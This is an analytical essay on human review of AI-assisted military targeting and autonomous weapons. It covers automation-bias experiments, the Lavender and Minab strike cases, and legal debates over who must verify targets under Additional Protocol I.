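Even a good link reduces the time a supervisor has to stop a strike. The Mini Harpy covers its last kilometre in about ten seconds. If the video arrives one second late and the order to stop takes another second to reach the weapon, the supervisor has at most eight seconds to decide, and less in practice because the weapon needs room to turn away.

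Link failures also tend to come when the weapon makes its final choice, because an enemy concentrates jamming around the things it wants to protect. Suppose a supervisor would stop 80% of wrong attacks when the link works, and the link works for 90% of a typical flight but survives only 30% of final approaches. The supervisor then stops 24% of wrong attacks, rather than the 72% that the average for the whole flight would suggest.

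Wondrasek argues that armies want onboard autonomy mainly because of jamming. If so, a veto is least likely to work in the conditions that make autonomous weapons most attractive. The drones at Zaporizhzhia had no antennas, so nobody could have vetoed the attack after launch.

If a weapon loses contact, it could be allowed to continue for a short time, but only against a target that a person has already approved. This compromise between carrying on and breaking off would prevent the weapon from starting a new search by itself.

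### Would a minimum delay help?

ARI proposes that Congress require at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the attack. Commanders could waive the rule when necessary. It would not apply to systems that intercept incoming rockets, shells or missiles, some of which have to react within milliseconds.

The five seconds come mainly from the driving studies. Drivers' understanding kept improving up to about seven seconds, and more time added little. ARI takes its upper limit from research in which position updates delayed by about ten seconds made combat identification significantly worse.

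This is thin evidence for a specific number, as ARI partly concedes when it notes how little research there is on weapons operators. A driver looks up at a familiar kind of scene, a road, whereas a reviewer may be looking at a grey blob from a thermal camera. The ten-second result concerns out-of-date positions, so it does not show that ten seconds of review with live data would do harm.

A five-second minimum would also do little to limit the number of approvals. A reviewer who spent only five seconds on each target could approve 720 an hour, so two reviewers could handle the army's 1,000. The rule would prevent instant approvals, and ARI is probably right that automation bias gets worse as review time gets shorter. But a limit on how many targets each person may review would help more. With a limit of 20 an hour, each target would get three minutes on average, and 1,000 decisions would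 require 50 reviewers.

The Tornado case, which ARI uses to support its proposal, fits it badly. The crew had about twelve times the proposed minimum delay and still fired. The rule might not have applied anyway, because the computer had labelled the jet an incoming missile, and ARI exempts defences against incoming missiles. If the exemption depends on the machine's classification, an aircraft misclassified as a missile loses the protection of the delay.

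The main military objection to human review is that delay loses engagements. An article in The Cipher Brief argues that if an enemy lets machines run the whole process, a human review step can be "both a safeguard and a structural disadvantage". Most of the article's figures concern cyberattacks, though, where attackers now exploit newly disclosed flaws within hours. Schogol, writing for the American military news site Task & Purpose, quotes the retired general Ross Coffman as saying that American adversaries are developing weapons that would detect movement and fire automatically.

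The objection is very strong for missile defence. A missile flying at 900 metres a second covers 4.5 kilometres in five seconds, and in the ship example the crew had only 1.7 seconds to spare. The objection is much weaker for an attack on a parked lorry, because the speed of enemy weapons doesn't affect how long the lorry stays there.

For most other targets, whether a delay is worthwhile depends on how many mistakes it reveals and how many real targets escape. Suppose an armed force plans to attack 100 vehicles it has identified as launchers, but 10 are civilian. If waiting one more minute reveals 4 of those mistakes and lets 3 real launchers escape, many commanders would accept the exchange, though perhaps not if each launcher was about to fire at a town. Armed forces could measure both numbers in exercises.

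A better objection, from an article in The Cipher Brief, is that a reviewer who approves everything slows the system down without making it safer. The article recommends either slowing the system or limiting its scope until a person can actually review its choices, or admitting that the decision is autonomous and designing the controls accordingly.

Missile defence often leaves no time for real review, so the controls have to come earlier. For the Patriot battery, these would have included narrowing the criteria, loading the identification codes and connecting to headquarters before anyone switched on the radar. When an attack can wait, the armed force can require approval for each target, so that no strike happens if the reviewer is slow or the link breaks.

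A rocket launcher that has just driven out of a barn is a harder case because it may fire within a minute or drive off and hide, and the commander has to guess which. Even so, the commander usually has longer to act than the few seconds a missile allows, and a second drone may be able to use that time to check from another angle what the vehicle is.

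## When a person does review the target, how many mistakes are caught?

Suppose a decision-support system proposes 100 targets, 10 of them wrong, and a person has time to review each one. The reviewer rejects 30% of the wrong targets and, by mistake, 5% of the right ones. On average, 92.5 targets are approved and 7 of those are wrong, so the share of wrong targets falls only from 10% to 7.6%. If independent information let the reviewer catch 80% of the wrong targets, with the same rate of mistaken rejections, 2 of the 87.5 approved targets would be wrong, or 2.3%.

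In general,

share of approved targets that are wrong = w(1 − c) / (w(1 − c) + (1 − w)(1 − r))

where w is the share of proposals that are wrong, c is the share of wrong proposals the reviewer rejects, and r is the share of right ones the reviewer rejects.

| Reviewer | Wrong targets rejected | Right targets rejected | Wrong targets approved | All targets approved | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
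| None | 0% | 0% | 10 | 100 | 10% |
| Ordinary | 30% | 5% | 7 | 92.5 | 7.6% |
| Strict but undiscerning | 30% | 30% | 7 | 70 | 10% |
| With independent information | 80% | 5% | 2 | 87.5 | 2.3% |

The strict reviewer prevents three wrong strikes, but crossing 30 targets off the list at random would prevent as many on average. The remaining list is as unreliable as before. Review makes a list more reliable only if c is larger than r.

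Adding a second ordinary reviewer may help little. If the two judge independently, the second catches 30% of the 7 remaining mistakes, leaving 4.9. If both draw the same conclusions from the same file, the second catches none of the 7.

### Why reviewers miss mistakes

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes two forms. A person makes an error of commission by acting on wrong advice, and an error of omission by failing to act because the system raised no alert.

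The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to reject a machine's advice when following it would give better results. This can also kill civilians. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

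Improving the software can make automation bias worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. If better software proposes only 4 wrong targets per 100 instead of 10, but the reviewer relaxes and catches 30% of them instead of 80%, the number that get through rises from 2 to 2.8.

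A reviewer who does not trust the machine can also miss mistakes, because the reviewer often sees only the data the machine used. If a database wrongly lists a building as a barracks, the software recommends striking it, and a sceptical analyst who opens the same entry also reads "barracks". As Human Rights Watch points out, the analyst's legal judgement then rests on information the analyst cannot check.

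Legal writers have paid less attention to this problem. *Applying precautions in target verification with AI decision support systems* notes that the discussion has focused on human operators, particularly their time, knowledge and biases. An analyst who had been warned about automation bias would still need other evidence, such as a recent photograph, to correct the entry for the barracks.

### Experiments with civilians

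*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes the largest experiment on military identification. The researchers asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. After five practice rounds, each person completed ten rounds, with 7 or 10 seconds in each to look at a partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, participants then received advice described as coming from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right.

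People with the least background in AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think people become overconfident about AI when they know a little about it, then learn its limits as they learn more.

Changing an answer is sensible when the advice is right, so these percentages are not error rates. The participants also had good reason to want help, since on average they got only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, hardly better than tossing a coin. The experiment is therefore better evidence of who is easily swayed than of how many mistakes a competent analyst would miss.

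Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) used a task with more vivid stakes in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. Participants saw eight aerial images for 0.65 seconds each, each marked with a symbol for enemies or for civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said which symbol it had carried, heard a robot's opinion, answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot described itself as fallible, and its advice was in fact random.

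When the robot disagreed with their identification, people reversed it 58.3% of the time in an experiment with 135 participants and 67.3% of the time in one with 423. Their accuracy in those cases fell from 72.1% to 53.8% in the smaller experiment and from 65.0% to 41.3% in the larger one. A life-sized robot in the room was no more persuasive than one on a screen. People still reversed their identification 65.1% of the time when the machine's answer appeared in a plain text box.

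Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that this is a long way from real targeting. The task was a memory test, and participants had nothing to check their memory against, so it was reasonable to give weight to a second opinion. Their mistake was to assume that the robot was good at the task. In the larger experiment they rated it more capable than themselves, although nobody had told them how often it was right. An analyst can usually reopen the image, so the results apply best when a reviewer has only a vague impression and the machine's answer, as may happen in some hurried reviews.

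Participants were somewhat less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" on advice to kill than to make the opposite change on advice to hold fire.

Professionals looking at familiar images can be misled too. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Hospitals and targeting cells differ, but these were trained people judging ambiguous images that a machine had labelled, which is much closer to target review than recalling a symbol is.

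### Experiments with military participants

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the aircraft test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. To measure automation bias, they used only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide. After adjusting for differences such as practice scores and knowledge of AI, they estimated that cadets followed wrong AI advice 8.3% of the time and civilians 18.2%.

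The cadets' results don't establish that officers would catch more than 90% of wrong targets. The cadets committed to an answer before seeing the AI's, whereas a target reviewer usually starts with the machine's proposal. The cadets also had the evidence they needed on the screen.

Cadets were generally reluctant to change their answers, which led them to reject both bad and good advice. Of the 516 easier rounds in which the AI contradicted a cadet, the cadet followed wrong advice in 20 and rejected correct advice in 229.

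*Black Box Warfare* (2026) comes closest to real targeting. It reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, using a detailed replica of a decision-support system used in military targeting. The legal scholar Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, summarises the results in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the system, especially if the strike would cause high collateral damage. Giving them more detailed information removed the difference. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

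This is good evidence against the assumption that soldiers approve whatever a machine proposes. It is weaker evidence that they catch mistakes, because a reviewer who distrusts the system may reject more of everything without being better at telling right targets from wrong ones, like the undiscerning reviewer in the table. Participants also knew that nobody would die and that researchers would read their answers. Shereshevsky calls this a single study with clear limitations.

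According to the abstract, which Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*, "explainable AI" features also reduced the aversion and promoted more thoughtful evaluation. Reducing aversion is useful only if the explanation helps the reviewer tell good recommendations from bad ones. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which simplistic or mentally demanding explanations could increase misplaced trust.

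People who have worked with a machine for months may give its advice no less weight than a person's. Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, had 62 American cadets work for three months with either a robot or a human adviser in a command exercise. The cadets then faced a dilemma that set soldiers' lives against civilians'. After the adviser urged them to minimise total deaths, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot changed their choice, as did 10 of the 21 with a human. When the adviser then urged them to protect civilians, 28 of the 30 who had changed their choice changed it again.

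The dilemma had no correct answer, so these numbers measure influence rather than error. Some cadets may have changed their choice simply because they were asked again, and there was no group without advice to compare them with.

### Lavender and the twenty-second review

Two wartime cases dominate the argument about human review. In both, decision-support software reportedly helped people choose targets, and people then ordered strikes with separate, non-autonomous weapons.

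Lavender is an Israeli system that reportedly rates how likely people in Gaza are to be members of armed groups. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972, citing Israeli intelligence officers, reported that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people early in the war. Officers said they often spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mostly to check that the target was a man. The magazine reported that the system was wrong in roughly 10% of cases.

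The Israeli army denied that it uses an AI system to identify terrorists. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said that analysts must examine each target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international law.

Researchers disagree about the 20-second figure. Citing later Washington Post reporting, Kahn and colleagues think the claim that operators had only seconds was probably incorrect, and that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels commanders had accepted. *Black Box Warfare* repeats the figure as something reports had suggested, according to a passage a reader quoted under Schneier's post. Both accounts could be partly true, since commanders who have accepted a certain error rate have less reason to insist on a long review.

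If officers checked only whether the target was a man, the review could catch a woman marked by mistake but not a male civilian mistaken for a fighter. A longer look at the same information would not have revealed the second mistake. If the 10% figure applied to everyone on the list, about 3,700 people were on it wrongly, though the army did not necessarily attack all of them. The independent examination that the army describes could catch far more mistakes. Records of how often analysts rejected a recommendation, and why, would help to establish which kind of review took place.

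Some Israeli reviews appear to have been thorough. Mimran, an Israeli specialist in military technology and law, told SIGNAL Media about taking part in deliberations where a team of experts weighed the intelligence, the risks, the military gain and the legality of attacking a target that a system had located. Mimran also said that commanders may disregard the recommendations of Habsora, the system that suggests targets to analysts. This account does not show how officers used Lavender, or how often such a team met when the war was most intense.

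### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cited UN and Iranian officials who put the toll at 168 or more. A UN mission later reported 157 dead. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarizes a Bloomberg investigation that found at least 123 of the dead were children and counted two missiles rather than one.

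The school was less than 100 yards from an Iranian Revolutionary Guard naval base and had once been inside the base's perimeter. Livingstone cites an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images, which found that a wall separating the two appeared between 2013 and 2016.

American officials cited in 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026) said that commercial satellite images from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. They said American analysts noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database. Some staff at Central Command, which ran the operation, had expected the Maven Smart System to flag outdated or inconsistent information about possible targets. A spokesperson for Palantir, which makes Maven, said the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence.

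If those staff took the absence of a warning as reassurance, they made an error of omission. The aircraft experiments could not measure this kind of error, because participants could change their answers only after receiving advice. Such errors may be especially hard to prevent, since nothing appears on the screen to make a reviewer stop and think.

AI's role in the strike is less certain than that of old data. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Erfan's article lists flawed intelligence, outdated images and staffing cuts alongside overreliance on AI, and attributes the findings to officials involved in an internal review. Its title, which has the Pentagon blaming AI, is therefore an overstatement.

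Investigators began work in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. By late October the Pentagon had not published the results. That month David Petraeus, a retired American general, said he believed a person had made the final decision. He is probably right, but a person can make the final decision without checking the recommendation.

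The public evidence doesn't show whether Maven made its own mistake or passed on a wrong entry. It also doesn't show how long anyone looked at the target, or whether the staff would have chosen the same building without Maven. An outdated database can also mislead people who don't use AI.

The case still shows why the reviewer's sources matter. If reviewers compared the recommendation only with the main database, they had almost no chance of finding this mistake, however carefully they read. Someone who opened a commercial image from 2018 would have had a fairly good chance of finding it.

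### What makes a review effective

Giving reviewers independent evidence is the best-supported way to help them catch mistakes. People followed wrong advice most often when they had nothing to check it against, as in the memory test, while cadets who could compare the aircraft with a guide seldom followed it. The two experiments differed in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive. It fits the research cited by Kahn and colleagues, which found that the designs that best counter automation bias prompt users to verify the output independently.

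To catch a mistake, a reviewer needs evidence from a source that can be right when the machine is wrong. A new image of the site might provide it, but a second analyst working from the same database entry would not.

Reviewers may also do better if they form their own view before they see the machine's. Holbrook and colleagues suggest requiring a period of deliberation before the AI's advice appears, or showing the advice only when the user asks for it. They cite an experiment in which similar measures reduced overtrust, but its participants were planning healthy meals. The method is also limited in targeting, because an analyst can judge independently whether a particular building is a barracks but cannot search a whole country for barracks before looking at the machine's list.

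A reviewer also needs the authority to refuse, though the evidence for this comes from cases and argument. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had the power to hold fire, but the army had trained it to trust the system. Kahn and colleagues point out that procedures can have the same effect if following them means relying on an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. Modern War Institute's *When AI is wrong, will our leaders know?* warns that soldiers may unconsciously shift responsibility to a system because it recommended or confirmed their choice. None of the experiments described here tested what happens when refusing a target angers a commander or slows an operation, so real reviewers may reject fewer wrong targets than the volunteers did.

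The evidence on training is mixed. The West Point cadets, who had studied both AI and military decision-making, did better than the civilians. But they were also better at the task from the start, scoring 77% in practice against 52%, and they took the test three years after the civilians. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores but acknowledge that they cannot prove training made the difference.

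Telling people that a machine makes mistakes does little at first to reduce their own errors. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, participants sorted images of dark and light cells with help from a simulated AI that gave wrong recommendations on one kind of image. Participants who had been warned got 32% of those images wrong, compared with 35% for those who had not and 4% for those working without the AI. The warning helped more in the second phase, when warned participants got 15% wrong and unwarned participants 24%.

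The more experienced radiologists were misled less often, but even the most experienced were wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong. Training may work better if it includes practice with the machine's actual mistakes, so reviewers learn which kinds of target it tends to get wrong.

Finally, reviewers need rest as well as enough time for each target. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* tested people who searched for undersea threats with and without software that pointed out possible targets. The software did not improve detection at times of day when people were alert. Fatigue made participants more confident in their false alarms, which is dangerous in someone whose job is to notice mistakes.

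Even a review that catches most mistakes may not offset a large increase in the number of targets. To illustrate how AI changes the scale, Shereshevsky compares a human-led process that finds 100 legitimate targets a year with a system that generates 50 a day. Suppose instead that 10% of the proposed targets are wrong in both cases. Without any review, the human-led process would lead to 10 wrong strikes a year. The AI system would propose 18,250 targets a year, 1,825 of them wrong, and reviewers who caught 80% of those mistakes would still miss 365.

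## Who must verify the target under the law of war, and when?

The main rule is Article 57(2)(a)(i) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Anyone who plans or decides on an attack must "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective, not a civilian, a civilian object or something under special protection, such as a hospital. They must also verify that nothing else in the Protocol forbids the attack. The United States and Israel have not joined the Protocol, but the same duty exists in customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty.

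During the negotiations, Switzerland and Austria argued that only senior commanders could realistically carry out such duties. Most armed forces now read the rule more broadly. The British military manual, which Sari quotes, extends responsibility from commanders-in-chief to a single soldier who opens fire on his own initiative. The duty depends on whether a person has any discretion over how to carry out the attack, so it would probably cover both the officer who orders the launch of an autonomous weapon and a specialist who chooses its confidence threshold for the mission.

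### What "feasible" requires

"Feasible" means practicable or practically possible in the circumstances at the time, taking humanitarian and military considerations into account. One early draft would have required attackers to "ensure" that they identified their targets correctly. The British delegation objected that nobody could meet an absolute obligation, and the negotiators agreed to require only what was feasible. An attacker who did everything feasible and still hit a school has therefore not broken this particular rule.

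Military considerations include competing demands for reconnaissance aircraft and the danger to troops who go for a closer look. A force may have to use a drone for a second look at a target if it has a spare one overhead, but not otherwise.

The treaty does not specify how sure the attacker must be, and Sari collects several answers. According to the ICRC's commentary on the Protocol, an attacker with even slight doubt should seek more information. Norway requires that the target is more likely than not to be lawful, while France and Spain require reasonable certainty. Britain gives the target the benefit of the doubt only if the doubt is substantial. The United States requires an honest belief held in good faith and rules out "mere speculation". Sari thinks no single level is right, because the certainty required should depend on the military advantage and the danger of a mistake.

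These differences affect where a user may set a weapon's threshold. In the earlier example of a drone searching among 600 civilian lorries, only 29% of the objects it accepted at the lower threshold were rocket launchers, which fails even the Norwegian standard. At the higher threshold, 71% were rocket launchers. That meets the Norwegian standard, but few people would call it reasonable certainty.

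The duty also continues until the attack. The British manual gives the example of an enemy headquarters that stops being a military objective once the unit moves elsewhere. Danish and Norwegian manuals add that putting a target on an approved list does not complete the duty, because the intelligence behind the entry has to stay current. This requirement is meant to prevent attacks like the strike on the school in Minab, which reportedly resulted from outdated information.

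### The four parts of verification

Sari divides verification into four parts. For a suspected rocket launcher, they would be:

- gathering information, for example by filming the vehicle and studying what is around it
- assessing its reliability, such as whether the film is recent and sharp enough
- legal characterization, which means deciding that a rocket launcher is a military objective
- individuation, which means confirming that the vehicle about to be struck really is that launcher

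The treaty expressly states only the legal characterization. Sari infers the rest from the meaning of "verify", the negotiating history and the practice of armed forces.

The argument that each target must be verified individually rests partly on international trials. Judges trying Pavle Strugar, a Yugoslav general, over the shelling of Dubrovnik's Old Town looked for credible intelligence about the specific target and found none. They did not accept an unsupported claim that enemy forces might have been inside the walls. In the case of Dragomir Milošević, who commanded Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo, the appeal judges required a case-by-case distinction between civilians and combatants and refused to assess attacks by the general character of the area.

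People can complete all four parts of the duty before they fire if a commander has picked out a particular launcher. When the commander sends a weapon to search for launchers instead, people can still decide that launchers are lawful targets, build the target profile and set the threshold. But they have no particular vehicle to examine yet, so only the weapon can match one to the profile. Sari therefore concludes that nobody can complete the duty at activation.

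The table applies this analysis to Harpy and to Sari's hypothetical version of the SPICE-250, which searches an area for several kinds of target.

| Part of verification | Radar-seeking weapon (Harpy) | Image-matching weapon (SPICE-250, hypothetical use) |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | People compile the signature library, and the weapon listens for emissions | People supply models and images of targets, and the weapon's camera searches the area |
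| Assessing reliability | People set the threshold, and the weapon scores each signal | People set the threshold, and the weapon scores each object's appearance |
| Legal characterization | People, before launch | People, before launch |
| Individuation | The weapon, by detecting a hostile emission | The weapon, by matching visible features and tracking the object until impact |

The image-matching weapon has the harder task, despite the similar entries in the last row, because it relies on proxy features and must keep tracking the right object after selecting it.

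Sari adds that if a weapon's software learns during use and changes its own target profile or threshold, it may stop applying the category that people approved and start making a new one. People would then no longer make the legal characterization entirely themselves.

### The ICRC's answer: judge every possible strike beforehand

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) differs on timing, arguing that people must determine whether an attack is lawful before they activate the weapon, since nobody intervenes afterward. The ICRC accepts that machines can perform some technical tasks, but says people cannot hand them the legal determination and must still judge whether those tasks are enough to make the attack lawful.

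On this view, an attack begins when someone activates the weapon, even if the strike comes hours later. The ICRC compares this with the treaty rules on mines, several of which apply from the moment someone lays the mine. If an autonomous weapon then strikes five separate vehicles, it carries out five attacks, all of which began at activation. Before activation, the user must ensure that any strike would be lawful, whatever triggers it, anywhere in the search area and at any time while the weapon is active.

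That is a very demanding standard, and the ICRC proposes strict limits to make it achievable. It would restrict these weapons' targets to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships, and keep the weapons out of places where civilians or civilian objects are present. Users would have to limit the area, duration and number of strikes, and be able to supervise and deactivate the weapon as far as feasible. The ICRC would ban weapons that target people and weapons whose effects the user cannot adequately understand, predict and explain.

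The limit on target types follows from how quickly legal status can change. A civilian bus carrying soldiers may be a military objective, but it could be back in civilian use by the time the weapon finds it. A tank's status is much more stable. A person's status can change within seconds, and a sensor may not be able to distinguish a soldier lowering his rifle to surrender from one about to raise it to his shoulder. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC complained that the Geneva draft no longer restricted these weapons to objects that are military by nature and did not ban weapons that target people.

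An invented example shows why area and duration matter. Suppose civilian vehicles that the weapon would mistake for launchers turn up at random, at an average rate of one per hour in every 1,000 square kilometres. The chance that the weapon encounters at least one is

1 − e^(−rAt)

where r is the rate per square kilometre per hour, A is the area in square kilometres and t is the time in hours. A weapon that searches 10 square kilometres for one hour has a 1% chance of encountering such a vehicle. If it searches 100 square kilometres for nine hours, Harpy's advertised maximum, the chance is about 59%. A user who judged beforehand that the weapon would meet no such vehicle would almost certainly be right in the first case and probably wrong in the second.

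### Three objections and a possible reply

In an article for the Lieber Institute, Sari raises three objections, one of which is that technical and legal work do not separate cleanly. A weapon that senses an object and compares it with a profile is gathering information and assessing its reliability, and the duty of verification requires both.

Another objection is that advance approval covers only a category of objects, while the law requires attackers to verify the particular object they attack. When the weapon is activated, nobody knows which object it will attack.

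Sari also finds a tension within the ICRC's paper. The paper warns against classifying objects in advance, because attackers have to keep checking their status, and says that attackers must keep collecting information up to the launch and, if feasible, during the attack. If the attack begins at activation, the checking has to continue after activation, and Sari argues that in a weapon that selects its own targets, the machine has to do it.

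Sari argues that the ICRC's position, taken literally, would make every autonomous weapon unlawful. People would have to make all the legal determinations before activation, but one of them must wait until the weapon has found its target. The ICRC does not accept that conclusion and would allow some autonomous weapons under restrictions.

The ICRC's best reply is that a person can make a conditional judgement. Before launch, an officer can decide that anything emitting a certain signal, in a certain area, during the next hour, is a lawful target. The weapon then establishes only whether an object meets those conditions. If the conditions are narrow enough, the officer's legal judgement covers any object that meets them. Picking out the individual object is then one of the technical tasks that the ICRC allows machines to perform, and people remain answerable for whether the weapon does it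 well enough.

The ICRC paper also largely answers the charge of inconsistency. It warns against classifying objects in advance but partly exempts those that are military by nature. It also calls for users who can watch the weapon and deactivate it, so a person can check the target as well as the machine.

This reply is weaker when the radio link fails or the user cannot see what the weapon sees. The ICRC then requires a mechanism that destroys or disables the weapon, which limits how long the weapon can do harm but does not verify the target. The officer's conditional judgement may also be wrong, for example if a friendly unit in the area uses the same model of radar. Sari is right that a judgement about a category is only a prediction about an object nobody has seen. But verification does not have to be perfect, only feasible, and in a small area of open sea such a prediction may be good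 enough.

The two positions are closer in practice than they look. Sari would let a machine perform a verification task only if the operator can anticipate how the machine will perform it and account afterwards for how it did. This is nearly the same as the ICRC's requirement that users understand, predict and explain the weapon's effects.

Sari and the ICRC also largely agree on when a person should check the target. According to Sari, if people can feasibly verify a target with more confidence than the machine, the duty to verify requires their involvement, other things being equal. The ICRC says that using an autonomous weapon does not excuse an army from taking a precaution that another weapon would have allowed. If an army has a parked lorry under observation and time to spare, both arguments imply that a person should check it before the strike.

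Sari and the ICRC disagree about a weapon that could reliably tell military lorries from civilian ones in a town. Sari would allow it to do all the verification if the military disadvantage of involving a human clearly outweighed the added protection. The ICRC would still forbid it, because a lorry is usually a military objective only while an army is using it.

Sari's test would adapt better than the ICRC's limits if the technology improved, but applying it requires knowing how often the weapon mistakes civilian objects for targets where it is used. Published tests do not measure this error rate. Until armed forces can show it, the ICRC's limits look like the safer rule.

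States have not agreed on who must verify the target or when. In its December 2025 draft, the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems called for "assessment of legal obligations by a human". Sari notes that similar words in the June 2026 draft could mean either that a person must answer for the assessment or that a person must carry out all of it. Human Rights Watch (2026) welcomed a later version under which a responsible chain of command would ensure that a human can assess compliance. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey said that references to human judgement and control create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control.

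### Can people delegate discretion at all?

The lawyers Lieblich and Benvenisti (2016), in *The obligation to exercise discretion in warfare*, argue that autonomous weapons are unlawful, the conclusion that Sari thinks the ICRC cannot avoid. They see modern warfare as states exercising executive power over individuals, and think that basic principles of administrative law should therefore apply, including the requirement that officials exercise proper discretion. They argue that a machine cannot do this, so a state that lets a machine choose its targets fails in its duty towards the people it attacks.

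*An Administrative Law Approach to the Problem of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Lieblich and Benvenisti, 2014), an earlier version, makes this comparison because most wars now involve a state fighting an armed group, with no clear limits in space or time. Military force then looks more like a continuing exercise of government power than a contest between two armies on a battlefield.

Administrative law in many countries does not let officials adopt a rigid policy and then refuse to consider exceptions. A benefits office that rejects every late application without reading the excuse may be acting unlawfully, even if it thought carefully about the deadline. By analogy, the officer who launches an autonomous weapon may exercise discretion when deciding where to send it and what it can attack, but careful thought before the launch would not make up for ignoring what happens afterwards.

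A stronger objection is that soldiers often have little discretion either. Orders exist largely to replace the soldier's judgment with the commander's. An artillery crew may fire at coordinates without seeing what is there, and nobody thinks this alone makes the attack unlawful.

This is a good argument against requiring discretion from everyone in the chain of command, but it does not fully answer Lieblich and Benvenisti. The crew must still refuse an obviously unlawful order, and somebody chose those coordinates for a reason. When Harpy dives on a radar, nobody has considered that location as a target.

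*Programmed to Obey* (2025) objects to autonomous weapons even if they follow the rules better than people do. The law of war permits attacks on legitimate targets but does not oblige anyone to carry them out. A soldier who finds an enemy asleep may lawfully shoot him or choose not to. Shany and Shereshevsky also emphasise this choice in *Autonomous weapons and the significance of choosing not to use force*.

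Designers could program some mercy into a weapon, for example by forbidding attacks on anyone lying down, but only for situations they had thought of. The argument is strongest for weapons that target people and applies little to those that target unmanned radars.

Human Rights Watch argued that fully autonomous weapons could not meet legal standards and that governments should ban them. Schmitt replied that if the weapons really cannot meet those standards, customary law already prohibits them, and anyone who holds this view has to explain why states need a new treaty. The ICRC answers that states disagree about what the existing rules require, so a treaty would make the limits clear. The dispute over verification supports the ICRC, since specialists have drawn opposite conclusions from the same sentence of Article 57.

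### Three ways to design the weapon

Like verification, the duty of proportionality depends on knowing the target, because both the expected civilian harm and the military advantage vary with the target and its surroundings. Sari argues that attackers can weigh the harm against the advantage only after the weapon has selected a target. The weapon could then return the decision to a person, make the legal assessment itself, or break off when an attack would require a judgement it cannot make.

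One option is for the weapon to find a candidate target, send its sensor data to an operator and wait for that person to decide. The Lieber Institute's article calls this operationally self-defeating because it slows the attack. That is true of a gun defending a ship, but less so of a drone that has found a parked lorry. The drone has still saved people the search, which may be most of the work. If the operator makes a real choice about the specific object, the weapon is no longer acting autonomously in that attack, so Sari's problem no longer arises. The drawbacks are that the design needs a working radio link and that the operator may approve the machine's mistakes.

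**Delegating it to the machine** can work reasonably well for individuation, as Harpy shows. Proportionality is much harder, because it depends partly on facts the sensor can't detect. Two launchers may look identical even though one is about to fire on a town and the other has run out of rockets. The value of destroying a target also changes with the wider battle, and a weapon that has been circling for hours may have no information about those changes. Sari reports near-universal agreement that present systems cannot make such judgements.

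A designer could instead set a fixed limit, such as no attack expected to kill more than one civilian. But people would then decide before launch how much harm was acceptable, without knowing what the weapon would attack. This is the same problem Sari identified in the ICRC's approach.

The least technically demanding approach is to have the weapon break off any attack that might harm civilians or civilian objects, because it then does not have to weigh that harm against military advantage. Sari's main concern is that this would make the weapon much less useful, since almost any target near a road or building could be off limits.

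It would also miss some of the cases it is supposed to avoid. Suppose a drone finds 40 real launchers, 15 of which have civilians or civilian property nearby. It detects them at 12 of those 15 and breaks off, but it also breaks off by mistake at 5 of the other 25. The army therefore leaves 17 launchers alone and attacks 23, including 3 with civilians or civilian property nearby, where it has not assessed whether the attack is proportionate.

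Harpy could not even do this, because a radio receiver cannot detect a family beside the antenna. An enemy could also protect launchers by unlawfully parking them next to houses.

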